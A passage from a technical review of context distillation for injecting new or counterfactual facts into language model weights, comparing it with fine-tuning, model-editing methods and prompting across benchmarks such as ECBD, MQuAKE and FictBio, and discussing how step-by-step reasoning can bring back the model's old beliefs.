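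For all three models tested on ECBD, distillation did better than every other method that changed the weights, but worse than putting the information in the prompt. For GPT-Neo, the prompt lowered perplexity by 9.1 and distillation lowered it by 5.7, about 63% as much. For LLaMA-2-7B, the prompt lowered it by 1.4 and distillation by 0.8, or 57% as much, though rounding could shift that figure by several points. When the models wrote their own continuations, distillation achieved 55% of the prompt's reduction for GPT-Neo and 43% for LLaMA-2-7B.

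Not all of that benefit comes from new knowledge. ECBD also has a set of sentences about well-known entities, such as SpaceX and Eminem, that appeared in GPT-Neo's training data. Putting an entity's definition in the prompt lowered the model's perplexity on these sentences from 37.0 to 31.7, and distillation lowered it to 34.5. Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest that distillation can make facts a model has already learned easier to retrieve. A definition may also lower perplexity just by making encyclopedic wording more likely.

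Fine-tuning on the definition did fairly well on Entity Inferences, but it lowered accuracy on other entities by 15.9 points. Distillation with GPT-3.5's continuations lowered it by only 1.6 points. On LLaMA-2-7B, the largest of the three models, fine-tuning made the ECBD sentences slightly harder to predict.

MEMIT and MEND, the hypernetwork method on which PropMEND builds, did much worse. A MEMIT edit barely changed GPT-2 XL's perplexity, and MEND raised GPT-Neo's by 4.2. Each figure comes from a single model. MEMIT's input was also awkward because the method needs a triple, so the experimenters used the entity's name as the subject and the last part of its definition as the object. Perplexity would stay about the same whether an edit failed outright or succeeded without propagating.

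### Scoring higher than the prompt

Distilled GPT-Neo scored 65.9% on Entity Inferences, compared with 60.0% for the unmodified model with the definition in its prompt. A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would only match the prompted score, so imitation alone does not explain the ten additional correct answers.

The most likely source of distillation's lead over the prompt is GPT-3.5, which wrote the continuations. Entity Inferences includes natural disasters and television shows from 2020 and 2021. GPT-3.5's training data ran to June 2021 and may have included facts about them that the definitions leave out. When GPT-Neo wrote its own continuations, the lead shrank to three questions, which could be chance. On ECBD, whose entities are all too recent to appear in GPT-3.5's training data, distillation never beat the prompt.

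The student trains on the teacher's probabilities, so GPT-3.5's knowledge can reach it only indirectly, through the topics that come up in GPT-3.5's continuations. Given a one-line definition of Intel's Arc graphics processors, GPT-3.5 wrote about gaming and media streaming, while one of GPT-Neo's continuations strayed to the Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer. Text that stays on topic gives the teacher more chances to apply the definition.

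### What the student learns about the name

The ablations described earlier, which swapped definitions and continuations, also give some evidence about whether the student associates the fact with the right name. When the experimenters paired the right definition with other entities' continuations, nothing in the text linked the definition to its entity, so the student could learn little more than a general bias towards the definition's topic.

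A general lean should also affect unrelated text, and perplexity on unrelated sentences did rise by 0.5 in this condition, the only one of the four where it rose. Putting the entity's name in front of the same continuations, which had about doubled the gain on the target sentences, also lowered perplexity on unrelated sentences by 0.4. The name apparently gives the student something to attach the fact to. But the differences on unrelated text are small and come from only 40 sentences.

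Wrong definitions did much less harm when distilled than when placed in the prompt. A random entity's definition in the prompt raised GPT-Neo's perplexity by 11.9, but distilling a random definition on the right entity's continuations raised it by only 2.6. Distillation kept well over half of the prompt's benefit from a correct definition but less than a quarter of the harm from a wrong one, so the student isn't simply a copy of the prompted model.

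### Many entities at once

Padmanabhan and colleagues also injected between 10 and 150 entities together by shuffling each entity's transfer set into one training set. Distillation still worked at the larger sizes, but MEMIT began to raise perplexity on the target sentences beyond 25 entities. This is surprising for a method designed for thousands of edits, and may again reflect the conversion of definitions into triples.

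Distillation didn't worsen GPT-2 XL's predictions about other entities, but it did worsen GPT-Neo's. The paper's abstract is therefore a little too favourable in reporting no loss of performance elsewhere with up to 150 entities.

### From one sentence to whole documents

Teaching a model a company's internal manuals requires injecting far more than one sentence per entity. Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, tested distillation on about 200 documents at a time. The documents came from Amazon reviews, Wikipedia, the New York Times and Reddit. The model wrote 30 training questions for each test question, without seeing the test questions, and answered them with the relevant document in its prompt. These answers formed the transfer set.

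They trained a LoRA adapter, a set of low-rank matrices added to the model's frozen weights. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the adapter could make changes of up to rank 512 to matrices in every layer, whereas ROME makes a rank-one change to a single matrix. Lower ranks worked less well for both distillation and fine-tuning.

The comparison conditions were fine-tuning on answers to the same training questions and retrieval, which searches the collection and puts the most relevant documents in the prompt. These are the percentages of correct answers for Qwen2.5-14B:

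| Method | Amazon | Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 16.5 | 61.9 | 31.2 | 16.7 | 43.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 78.2 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 71.5 | 68.8 |
| Distillation | 85.5 | 94.9 | 92.6 | 77.6 | 73.4 |
| Retrieval | 87.1 | 97.1 | 94.8 | 81.3 | 83.5 |
| Distillation and retrieval | 88.4 | 97.3 | 96.3 | 83.6 | 87.0 |

On the first four sets, distillation recovered between 94% and 98% of what retrieval added. Borrowing from a separate model such as GPT-3.5 can't explain this, because the same model wrote the questions and answers and served as the teacher. Using a 72-billion-parameter model for the answers and the teacher's probabilities lowered the scores on all four sets. Kujanpää and colleagues think the student then spends part of its training copying the larger model's style.

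These shares are far higher than the 52% and 67% that Cho and colleagues got from their best method on research papers, but the two experiments differ too much to compare directly. Cho and colleagues put the right paper in the prompt and scored answers by word overlap, while Kujanpää and colleagues used a search that sometimes missed the right document and had a language model mark each answer right or wrong. Reddit posts, for example, often resemble one another, which makes the right one hard to find. On those posts, distillation with Llama-3-8B scored slightly higher than retrieval, 79.5% to 78.6%, but it might not have beaten a prompt that always contained the right post.

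The first four sets also test recall more than propagation. The answers to their questions are stated in the documents, and the student was trained on about 150 questions about each document. HotpotQA is a better test of propagation because its questions require facts from more than one paragraph, whereas each training question came from a single paragraph. On HotpotQA, distillation's share of the benefit dropped to 75% for Qwen2.5-14B and was 78% for Llama-3-8B.

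That is still a sizeable gain on a type of question the student never practised. It shows that the model can combine facts it learned from separate paragraphs in one answer, though not how often it does so. The unmodified model already answered 43.5% correctly, so for some questions it may have known all but one of the necessary facts. A search that missed one of the two paragraphs would also lower the retrieval score and make distillation's share look larger.

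Distillation is less sensitive than fine-tuning to errors in the training answers. Kujanpää and colleagues sampled the answers at a high temperature, which makes them more varied and sometimes wrong. Fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce wrong tokens, while distillation trains it to match the teacher's probabilities, which can still favor the right answer. On the Reddit set, noisier answers lowered the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B's score from 69.8% to 64.1%, but the distilled model's score barely changed, from 79.0% to 79.5%.

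They also tried to limit what the model forgets. On six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning benchmark, Llama-3-8B's average fell from 38.3 to 34.0 after distillation and to 31.9 after fine-tuning. They then filled half of each training batch with general instructions unrelated to the documents. Teacher and student received identical prompts for these, so the loss penalised any change in the student's behaviour. This raised the average to 37.2 but lowered scores on the injected knowledge by about a point or less. With 200 training questions for each test question and a separate question-writing model, the average reached 37.9, and the distilled model beat retrieval on three of the four document sets.

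### Using the document itself as the transfer set

Writing questions and answers for every document takes a lot of computation. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) introduces DiSC, a method that avoids this step. DiSC picks several sentences from a document. For each one, the student reads only the sentence, while the teacher also reads everything before it. Unlike the 2023 method, DiSC counts every token of the sentence in the loss, even when the sentence doesn't name its subject.

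Researchers trained four models on 3,226 biomedical documents from BioASQ and tested them with 209 multiple-choice questions. For each method, they chose the best version that lost no more than about five points on tests of instruction-following, mathematics and programming.

| Model | No change | Fine-tuning | 2023 distillation method | DiSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.8 | 64.4 | 65.4 | 71.2 |
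| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.2 | 73.1 | 76.9 | 81.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3 | 80.8 | 80.3 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.5 | 88.7 | 85.1 | 89.9 |

DiSC scored highest on all four models, but each question counts for about half a point, so its lead over fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B was two questions. The 2023 method, which did well on single definitions, beat fine-tuning on only two of the models. Many of the questions concern established medicine, and the unmodified models already answered most of them correctly, so these gains are weaker evidence than those on ECBD that the methods teach unfamiliar facts.

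### Training on inferences made in advance

Distillation's advantage over fine-tuning on a bare fact could come from the teacher's probabilities or from the extra text in the transfer set. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) added such text to ordinary fine-tuning, which helps separate the two explanations.

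They first compared fine-tuning with prompting on the same invented facts, mainly using Gemini 1.5 Flash. One training set had 3,600 examples about fictional celebrities. For one group of celebrities, the name always came before the description, as in a sentence that introduces Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time". The test reversed the order, giving the model a description and asking it to choose from four names. With the whole training set in its prompt, the model was nearly always right. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The training set also contained a second group of celebrities whose names sometimes followed a description, and the fine-tuned model always chose the names it had seen in that position.

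The prompt's advantage over fine-tuning was smaller on a richer set of facts. Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense and wrote 2,200 short articles about them. A model told that gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, for example, should conclude that gruds are rony. Fine-tuning alone did better than chance even on reversals, perhaps because other sentences in the articles supported the reversed statement. The prompt helped least with categories that had only one fact in the articles. With a smaller version of Gemini, prompting did worse than fine-tuning on some of the tests, including deductions like the one about gruds.

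Next, they had a language model write down consequences of the training text. They asked it to rephrase and reverse each sentence. Separately, they put the whole training set in the prompt and asked what followed from one particular document. They added the results to the training data and fine-tuned again. On the celebrity reversals, the fine-tuned model now did about as well as the prompted one, and on the nonsense categories it often did better.

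This procedure is close to context distillation without the teacher's probabilities, so its success suggests that the extra text accounts for much of distillation's advantage. The results on GPT-Neo partly support this. Fine-tuning on the definition plus GPT-3.5's continuations scored 66.5% on Entity Inferences, slightly above distillation. On ECBD, though, its perplexity was 28.9, worse than the 25.3 from distillation on the same continuations. Kujanpää and colleagues likewise found distillation five to seven points ahead on Qwen2.5-14B when both methods used the same questions. The teacher's probabilities seem to help once the test goes beyond simple associations.

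A model trained this way may also have less to infer at test time. If a model with the news in its prompt has already written that the slogan of Robert Sterling's company is "I'm lovin' it", the student can store that sentence as a separate fact. It could then pass a propagation test without combining any facts, and fail on a consequence that the transfer set doesn't state. The HotpotQA gains are evidence that students can do more than recall such sentences, but most tests of distillation don't check whether the transfer set already contained the tested inference.

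In *RoDeL*, Yan, Mao and colleagues (2026) train the teacher as well, because the quality of its text matters. The teacher writes several sets of answers for each document, and RoDeL distils each set into a separate adapter. The teacher gets a higher reward when the student answers new questions better with the resulting adapter. On Qwen3.5-4B, with 270 training documents, one of RoDeL's two versions came first on each of ten test sets.

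Reversals are probably still a weak point of the 2023 procedure. Its loss covers only the tokens after the entity's name, so a sentence that names McDonald's once can train the student to produce "Robert Sterling" after "McDonald's", but not "McDonald's" after "Robert Sterling". The sample sentences from ECBD and Entity Inferences all name the entity before the gap, so a model could score high on either set and still fail completely in the other direction.

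## Distilled facts that replace what the model believed

When a new fact replaces an old one, the teacher and the student both start with the old fact in their weights. The teacher has the new fact in its prompt, but it may answer without using it, apply it to the wrong subject, or repeat it while expressing doubt that it is true. Distillation can pass any of these faults on to the student.

### Early tests with false facts

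The earliest tests used CounterFact, the collection of false facts that Meng and colleagues built to evaluate ROME. Snell and colleagues chose one fact for each of CounterFact's 34 relations and distilled them into TK-Instruct, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. The teacher's prompt contained the new fact, an instruction to leave unrelated facts alone, and worked examples explaining when the new fact applied. The scores are the percentage of questions on which the model gave the correct object a higher probability than the incorrect one.

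| Model | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 34 | 80 |
| Teacher | 73 | 58 |
| Student after distillation | 79 | 48 |
| GPT-3 with the teacher's prompt | 65 | 75 |
| ROME | 89 | 74 |

ROME did better than the student on both measures, but Snell and colleagues warn that the methods aren't directly comparable, since distillation used far more computation. The underlying models probably differed too, because ROME was designed for GPT-style models and TK-Instruct is built on T5, which has a different architecture.

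With the new fact in its prompt, the teacher preferred the wrong object for 42% of neighbouring facts, about twice the error rate of the same model without the prompt. Distillation trains the student to match the teacher's predictions, so a student that imitated this teacher perfectly would also get 42% wrong. The actual student got 52% wrong. Snell and colleagues expected better teachers to solve much of this problem, and GPT-3 did make fewer such errors with the same prompt. They couldn't test this by distilling GPT-3 because OpenAI's interface didn't allow it.

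Padmanabhan and colleagues ran the method they had developed for new entities on 150 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL. They used a stricter test of neighbouring facts, on which even the unedited model scored only 53.7.

| Method | Neighbouring facts | Direct prompts | Paraphrases | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 53.7 | 19.3 | 23.7 | 26.6 |
| Distillation | 22.8 | 79.3 | 68.0 | 42.2 |
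| ROME | 13.8 | 100.0 | 95.3 | 32.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 10.5 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 25.8 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 40.9 | 99.3 | 42.7 | 51.8 |

Distillation did less damage to neighbouring facts than ROME, but it failed on about a fifth of the direct prompts, and its neighbourhood score was less than half the unedited model's. The same method had barely affected GPT-2 XL's other predictions when it taught facts about new entities. Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest that blatantly false statements may do more damage than true statements about new entities. The low score on direct prompts may come from the teacher. If GPT-2 XL still gives Paris substantial probability with the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome in its context, the student learns to do the same.

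The In-Context Editing method of Qi and colleagues also fine-tunes the student on the new answer, which guards against a teacher that fails to use its context. On counterfactual edits to Llama-2-7B-chat, its portability was barely better than that of fine-tuning alone, but it did less damage to unrelated knowledge, scoring 45.9% on locality compared with 40.8% for fine-tuning and 21.1% for ROME.

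Even that improvement is hard to attribute to the new fact in the teacher's context, because adding the context with a frozen teacher lowered locality from 55.1% to 50.1%. The clearer benefit was in the quality of the text. Qi and colleagues measured how unlikely the edited model's text after the new answer was under the original model, divided by how unlikely the question and answer themselves were. This ratio was 19 for their method, 55 for fine-tuning and 110 for ROME.

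### Stories and multi-hop questions

Gao and colleagues argue that most editing methods train a model to recall a new fact but not to use it. If every training question asks who runs McDonald's, for example, the model gets no practice at using the answer for anything else. They therefore changed both the teacher's context and the questions.

The teacher's prompt included a news item for every fact, even the absurd ones. To support the claim that baseball comes from Japan, one item reported that archaeologists had found Japanese rulebooks from 1630. The prompt also included a statement that the news superseded anything the teacher had learned about the topic.

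The model to be edited then wrote questions that required combining the new fact with something it had already learned. For the false fact that Martin Luther King Jr. is a citizen of Vietnam, it wrote questions about the capital of the country where the man who gave the "I Have a Dream" speech is a citizen, and about the noodle soup that people there eat for breakfast. After a filter removed questions that didn't depend on the new fact, about 58 questions per fact remained for FictBio and about 31 for the counterfactual edits from MQuAKE. The teacher answered each question two or three times with the story in its prompt, and the student trained on those answers with forward KL, using a rank-128 LoRA adapter on every linear layer.

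Distilling facts this way takes a lot of compute for fact editing. Qwen3-32B needed 0.6 GPU-hours per fact on FictBio and 0.26 on MQuAKE, whereas a ROME edit to a small model takes seconds.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on three sets. FictBio has its 38 plausible changes of officeholders, company heads and headquarters. From MQuAKE's counterfactual set they kept 341 edits, after removing impossible ones such as moving the United Kingdom to Oceania. The third set, ReCoE, has 3,263 counterfactual facts, with questions that require the model to compare, count, sort, add up or subtract. As in RippleEdits, they left out questions that the unedited models lacked the background knowledge to answer. These are the results for Qwen3-32B when it answered without step-by-step reasoning:

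| Method | FictBio, direct | FictBio, portability | MQuAKE, direct | MQuAKE, portability | MQuAKE, locality | ReCoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 90.3 | 3.0 | 78.0 | 11.7 | 69.9 | 25.1 |
| MEMIT | 91.2 | 3.6 | 93.2 | 12.8 | 75.4 | 26.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.5 | 4.3 | 97.6 | 17.6 | 76.1 | 41.8 |
| In-Context Editing | 98.2 | 68.7 | 77.4 | 18.0 | 75.2 | 53.9 |
| Fine-tuning, direct questions | 100 | 86.5 | 100 | 23.7 | 52.7 | 28.8 |
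| Distillation, direct questions | 100 | 88.7 | 99.8 | 36.0 | 61.2 | 65.5 |
| Distillation, multi-hop questions | 100 | 93.8 | 98.6 | 89.0 | 83.3 | 78.9 |

AlphaEdit is a fairer example of locate-and-edit methods than ROME here, because it was built for large numbers of edits. It stored nearly all the facts, but its portability was only 4.3 on FictBio and 17.6 on MQuAKE, so failed edits don't explain the low scores.

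He and colleagues offer an explanation, which they call "hopping too late", for why ROME edits can fail on two-hop questions. It probably applies to AlphaEdit as well. To name the head of government of Konishi Yukinaga's country, a model first has to identify the country as Japan. If it does so only in a layer above the edited one, the edit for "Japan" never takes effect. They also found that an edited model sometimes gives the edited answer whatever the question is about. Their remedy, Redundant Editing, raised accuracy on two-hop questions by at least 15.5 percentage points, with some loss of specificity and natural wording. They describe the gain as a 96% increase, which implies a rise from roughly 16% to 32%. Fine-tuning and distillation may avoid the problem because the adapter changes every layer, so the new fact could be available in whichever layer the model identifies Japan.

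### How much is owed to the loss, and how much to the questions?

Three rows of the table allow a rough answer. Fine-tuning and distillation on direct questions used the same paraphrased questions, and both trained an adapter of the same size. They differ in that distillation has a teacher that reads the story and supplies full probability distributions. The two distillation rows have the same kind of teacher and the same loss but different questions. These are the portability scores for both models, again without reasoning:

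| Test set and model | Fine-tuning, direct questions | Distillation, direct questions | Distillation, multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FictBio, Qwen3-32B | 86.5 | 88.7 | 93.8 |
| FictBio, Llama 3.1-70B | 84.8 | 92.9 | 96.4 |
| MQuAKE, Qwen3-32B | 23.7 | 36.0 | 89.0 |
| MQuAKE, Llama 3.1-70B | 24.9 | 52.6 | 84.8 |
| ReCoE, Qwen3-32B | 28.8 | 65.5 | 78.9 |
| ReCoE, Llama 3.1-70B | 29.7 | 65.0 | 77.9 |

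On MQuAKE with Qwen3, the teacher adds 12 points and the multi-hop questions add 53. With Llama the two contributions are closer, at 28 and 32. On ReCoE the teacher adds more, about 36 points to the questions' 13. Gao and colleagues emphasise the questions, which is right for MQuAKE. Judging by ReCoE, though, a teacher with a story in its prompt can add more than the multi-hop questions, even when the teacher answers only direct questions.

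These calculations depend on the order in which the components are added, and Gao and colleagues didn't test ordinary fine-tuning on the multi-hop questions and the teacher's answers. If that scored 85 on MQuAKE, the distillation loss would hardly matter once the questions were good. This is a real possibility, because in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on inferences written in advance did about as well as putting the facts in the prompt. The table does show that distillation on direct questions is not enough for MQuAKE.

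FictBio is the least informative of the three sets for this purpose, because fine-tuning already scores over 84 on it. In all the ordinary FictBio questions that the paper quotes, the model uses old knowledge to get from a person or a band to a country, and the answer is the name of the new officeholder. Fine-tuning also did very well on RippleEdits questions of this kind, where copying the edited answer was enough. MQuAKE questions can require the model to chain as many as four new facts, and fine-tuning on single facts gives it no practice at that.

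Distilling on multi-hop questions also did less damage to neighbouring facts than distilling on direct ones. On MQuAKE, Qwen3's locality was 96.5 before editing, 61.2 after distillation on direct questions and 83.3 after distillation on multi-hop ones. Llama's locality was 68.7 after direct questions and 94.0 after multi-hop ones. Gao and colleagues don't explain the difference, but direct questions probably encourage a shortcut. If every training question about King has the answer "Vietnam", the student can learn to say "Vietnam" whenever King comes up. That shortcut fails when the answers are Hanoi, a soup and a river delta. Editing barely changed Qwen3's general knowledge. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was 86.8 before editing and between 86.1 and 86.8 afterwards.

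### Are the test questions too much like the training questions?

A model trained on dozens of multi-hop questions about a fact may do well on other multi-hop questions about it only because it has learned the question format. To check this, Gao and colleagues randomly rewrote each test question as a differently worded request, a sentence with a blank, a true-or-false statement or a multiple-choice question. The multi-hop student had evidently not just memorised a template, since its score went from 93.8 to 94.1 on FictBio and from 89.0 to 87.2 on MQuAKE. Scores for fine-tuning fell by about six points on each.

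The rewriting changes a question's form but keeps its chain of facts, so a second kind of similarity remains. The training questions for the new British prime minister, Eleanor Sterling, ask who leads the country where the Magna Carta was signed, where the Beatles started and where Adele comes from. A test question might ask the same about the writer Johann Hari. By then the student has been trained dozens of times to get from something British to Eleanor Sterling, which is useful but much narrower than being able to use the fact in any inference.

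Test questions that combine two or more new facts are better evidence, because the student usually hasn't practised the combination. When the model wrote training questions for one MQuAKE edit, it was instructed not to build them from the other edits about the same subject. However, the results don't separate test questions with two or more edits from those with only one.

For FictBio, Gao and colleagues wrote 32 such questions by hand. One asks who heads the government of the city where the company that developed Android has its headquarters. In the edited world, Google has moved to New York, where Cassandra Vane is the new mayor. The multi-hop student answered 71.9% of the questions correctly without reasoning and 99.0% with it. The student trained on direct questions scored 62.5% and 84.4%, and the fine-tuned model scored 36.5% and 37.5%.

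Some of the 32 questions must be easier than they look, because the model edited with ROME got 13.5% of them right but only 3.0% of the ordinary questions. One asks whether the countries led by Sofia Carrasco and Luis Alejandro Castillo share an official language, and a model could guess "Yes, Spanish" from the names. But guessing can't account for the student's score of 99%. The student seems able to combine facts it learned separately, at least when the facts are plausible and it can write out the steps.

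It also needs a fair number of training questions to do so. With half as many questions, the ordinary FictBio score without reasoning fell only from 93.8 to 92.0, but the score on questions with several new facts fell from 71.9 to 57.3.

### When reasoning brings the old belief back

Step-by-step reasoning helped the multi-hop student on FictBio, but on MQuAKE it lowered the student's portability from 89.0 to 43.6 and even its score on direct questions from 98.6 to 72.3.

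This student had trained only on final answers. The reasoning section in its training text was empty, so the loss covered only answer tokens that came right after an empty section. When the model reasons, its answer depends on the long passage it writes first. In one example, the question was about the official language of a country that the model had identified as Japan. The model recalled the edited fact and concluded that the answer should be Swedish. It then added that in reality the official language of Japan is Japanese, and gave that as its answer. The student had never trained on reasoning about whether a new fact is true, so nothing had made such a correction less likely.

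How implausible the edits are also matters. The FictBio student was also trained on answers alone, but reasoning didn't hurt its performance, presumably because a new prime minister is a plausible change. Llama 3.1-70B, which writes much shorter reasoning, lost only 6.5 points on MQuAKE. The fine-tuned Qwen3 lost nothing, but that was because it had mostly stopped reasoning. When asked to think step by step, it often left the reasoning section blank and gave a name.

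Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, measured the same behaviour in other edited models by counting how often a model states the new fact and then contradicts it within the same answer. They tested two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on a subset of MQuAKE's counterfactual edits. When asked directly, the edited Llama models contradicted the new fact after stating it in 4.1% to 29.3% of cases, depending on the editing method. The study also used a harder question that named both the old and the new answer and asked the model to say more about the subject. The share of cases with a contradiction on at least one of the two questions was nearly 30% for AlphaEdit and reached 47.3% for AdaLoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters.

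Li and colleagues then forced the unedited Qwen model to begin its answer with the new fact and let it continue. It contradicted the statement 95.6% of the time. They conclude that the problem is overwriting isolated facts in itself, because no edit had damaged this model's weights. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because an unedited model has no reason to accept that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and should correct the claim. The edited models contradicted themselves far less often, so the edits had evidently changed more than the first few words of the answer.

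When the prompt included a story explaining the change, such as a diplomatic agreement to dismantle the tower and move it to Rome, the rate fell from 95.6% to 6.6%. The models accept a surprising fact much more readily when they have an explanation for it.

### Training on the teacher's reasoning

If the old belief returns during reasoning, one remedy is to train on reasoning. Gao and colleagues had the teacher write out its reasoning with the story in its prompt, then distilled both the reasoning and the answer into the student. Some of this reasoning compared the story with the old information and concluded in favor of the new fact. The student's MQuAKE portability with reasoning rose from 43.6 to 83.0, and its score on direct questions rose from 72.3 to 97.9. The choice of questions still mattered, because training on reasoning gave a portability of only 60.8 when the training questions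 were direct instead of multi-hop.

On FictBio the same change lowered ordinary portability from 94.4 to 89.8, and the score on questions with several new facts from 99.0 to 58.3. The student had learned pieces of the teacher's reasoning and inserted them where they didn't belong. One test question was whether the British prime minister and the chief executive of McDonald's have different surnames. The student correctly named Eleanor Sterling and Robert Sterling. It then repeated a step from a training question about who runs the company that sells Chicken McNuggets, and added from Robert Sterling's biography that he had been an executive at Coca-Cola. Its output went on to express doubt that it had any information about McDonald's, and it answered "unknown, Sterling".

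Whether to train the student on final answers alone or to include the reasoning depends on how believable the new fact is to the model. Final answers are enough for a believable change, and the reasoning mostly adds noise. If the fact is hard to reconcile with the model's earlier training, the training data needs to include reasoning that resolves the conflict. Real news is normally believable, so a developer updating a model with it would need only the final answers.

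Li and colleagues also trained on reasoning, with a two-stage method called CODE. The student first fine-tunes on the teacher's reasoning, using for each question the passage that gives the new answer the highest probability under the unedited model. Training only on the teacher's reasoning gives the student no practice at recovering when its own reasoning expresses doubt. In the second stage, the student therefore writes its own reasoning without the story, and the teacher, which has the story, corrects it at every token through forward KL. In Cho and colleagues' tests with random codes, forward KL on the student's own text also worked well, as long as the answers were short.

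On the counterfactual edits, CODE's models contradicted themselves in 4.4% to 11.9% of cases, compared with up to 57.6% for the other methods. Accuracy on two-hop questions reached 75.3%. The basic version of CODE trains only on direct questions, so this is some evidence that a student can learn to use a fact without training on multi-hop questions if its training includes reasoning about how the fact came to be true. Gao and colleagues used different models and edits, so their 60.8 is not directly comparable.

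### The sceptical teacher

The story turned out to matter most when the student trained on reasoning. Gao and colleagues repeated their experiments with a bare sentence in place of the news item. In FictBio the teacher still had the new officeholder's biography, so only the news item was missing. These are the portability scores for Qwen3-32B after training on multi-hop questions:

| Training text | Tested | FictBio, story | FictBio, bare fact | MQuAKE, story | MQuAKE, bare fact |
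|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Without reasoning | 93.8 | 95.2 | 89.0 | 77.0 |
| Answers only | With reasoning | 94.4 | 81.7 | 43.6 | 16.3 |
| Reasoning and answers | With reasoning | 89.8 | 0.7 | 83.0 | 4.0 |

Stories did not help on every measure, although the paper says they always do. For FictBio without reasoning, the bare fact did slightly better than the story on ordinary questions but worse on questions with several new facts. In the last row, removing the story eliminated nearly all the benefit of the training. The model correctly answered only 10.5% of direct FictBio questions, compared with 100% when the teacher had the story.

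The problem was that the teacher accepted the new fact only with reservations, as its reasoning shows. The prompt presented the bare fact as the most recent knowledge, overriding anything the teacher had learned before. Yet when working through a question about New York's new mayor, the teacher wrote "That's probably a fictional scenario" and named the real mayor, Eric Adams. It then went along with the new fact because the user had said so. These reservations did no harm for the teacher, because the fact was in its prompt and its final answer was consistent with it.

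The student learned to treat the fact in the same way, as something to accept because a user has supplied it, but in use no user supplies it. Asked about the head of government in the city where the publisher Grove Press has its headquarters, the student identified the city as New York, wrote "I don't recall any mayor changes in NYC recently", and answered Eric Adams. Another student had trained on direct questions with the same bare facts. It could name Cassandra Vane when asked who ran the city, though it called the information possibly "hypothetical or fictional", and it also answered Adams to the question about Grove Press.

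Distillation trains the student to copy the teacher's text, including any signs that the teacher accepts or doubts the fact. Answers alone don't show these signs, because the teacher answers "Cassandra Vane" either way. That would explain why the bare fact did so little harm in the first row of the table. But a student trained only on answers doesn't learn any reasons for them, and on MQuAKE it dropped the new answer in most cases once it began to reason.

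A news story probably helps because it can present the new fact as a recent change rather than a contradiction. Adams was mayor when the teacher's training data ended, but someone else could have taken office since. It is less clear why a story also helps with the claim that baseball originated in Japan, which would mean that everyone had been mistaken. Stories are also longer and more detailed than a single sentence, and the experiments don't separate the effects of length and detail from the effect of plausibility.

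### Compared with facts in the prompt

Gao and colleagues also tested the unedited Qwen3-32B with the new facts in its prompt. The oracle version received exactly the facts each question required. The RippleCoT version had to retrieve the facts from a store and also received worked examples of multi-hop reasoning. The distilled model used whichever form of training suited the test set. All three reasoned before answering.

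| Method | FictBio | FictBio, several new facts | MQuAKE | MQuAKE, new question forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle prompt | 97.5 | 99.0 | 93.5 | 91.2 |
| RippleCoT | 93.8 | 90.6 | 83.2 | 77.2 |
| Multi-hop distillation | 94.4 | 99.0 | 83.0 | 82.8 |

The distilled model comes within about three points of a perfect prompt on plausible facts but trails it by about ten on counterfactual ones. Distillation roughly matches the retrieval system on ordinary questions and does better on questions that involve several new facts or take new forms. Its prompts are also much shorter, averaging 32 tokens compared with 775.

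With the facts in its prompt, the oracle scored 93.5 on MQuAKE, while the same model scored 4.0 after distilling reasoning about bare facts. A fact in the prompt can work very well even if it contradicts the model's older knowledge, because the model only has to follow the prompt. Once the fact is in the weights, it has to override that knowledge without support from the prompt.

In all these results, the model learned every fact in a set together. Gao and colleagues also divided the facts into five batches and trained on one after another. After the fifth MQuAKE batch, Qwen3's portability on the earlier batches was 87.2 without reasoning and 82.9 with it, so the student had lost little. The model edited with AlphaEdit still answered 97.4% of direct questions about its earlier batches correctly without reasoning, but its portability on them was 18.8. The student retained the FictBio facts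 equally well on ordinary questions. On the 32 questions that combine several new facts, however, its score with reasoning was 54.2, compared with 99.0 when it had learned all the facts at once. Its score without reasoning hardly changed. The drop with reasoning is the one result that conflicts with Gao and colleagues' description of their method as stable under sequential updates.

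## Whether injected facts survive later updates

A model usually keeps changing after it is given a new fact, since its developer may add more facts or fine-tune it for another task. How well the fact survives these updates is evidence about how the weights store it. If they store Robert Sterling's appointment the same way as facts from the model's original training, later training should weaken both at about the same rate. If the model loses the appointment faster, that would suggest the weights store it differently. Equal rates would be weaker evidence that the storage is the same, because two different kinds of storage could be equally durable.

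Gao and colleagues found that distilled facts mostly survived when four more batches followed, but facts often arrive one at a time. O'Neill (2026), in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, tested that case with invented facts, most of which contradict a familiar default. One of them is that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. Each fact came with five types of question, along these lines:

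| Type | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | What is odd about Zorvathine and temperature? | It melts below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What happens to Zorvathine at −15 °C? | It melts |
| Application | How could someone liquefy a block of it? | Cool it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Would a Zorvathine flask hold liquid nitrogen? | No, the cold would melt it |
| Counterfactual | Does cooling the solid metal melt it or keep it frozen? | It melts |

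O'Neill graded every answer twice. Strict grading requires the conclusion the question asks for, while lenient grading also accepts a statement that implies it. For example, the answer "Zorvathine melts below −10 °C" to the flask question passes only the lenient test. The difference between the two scores therefore measures how often a model states a fact without using it.

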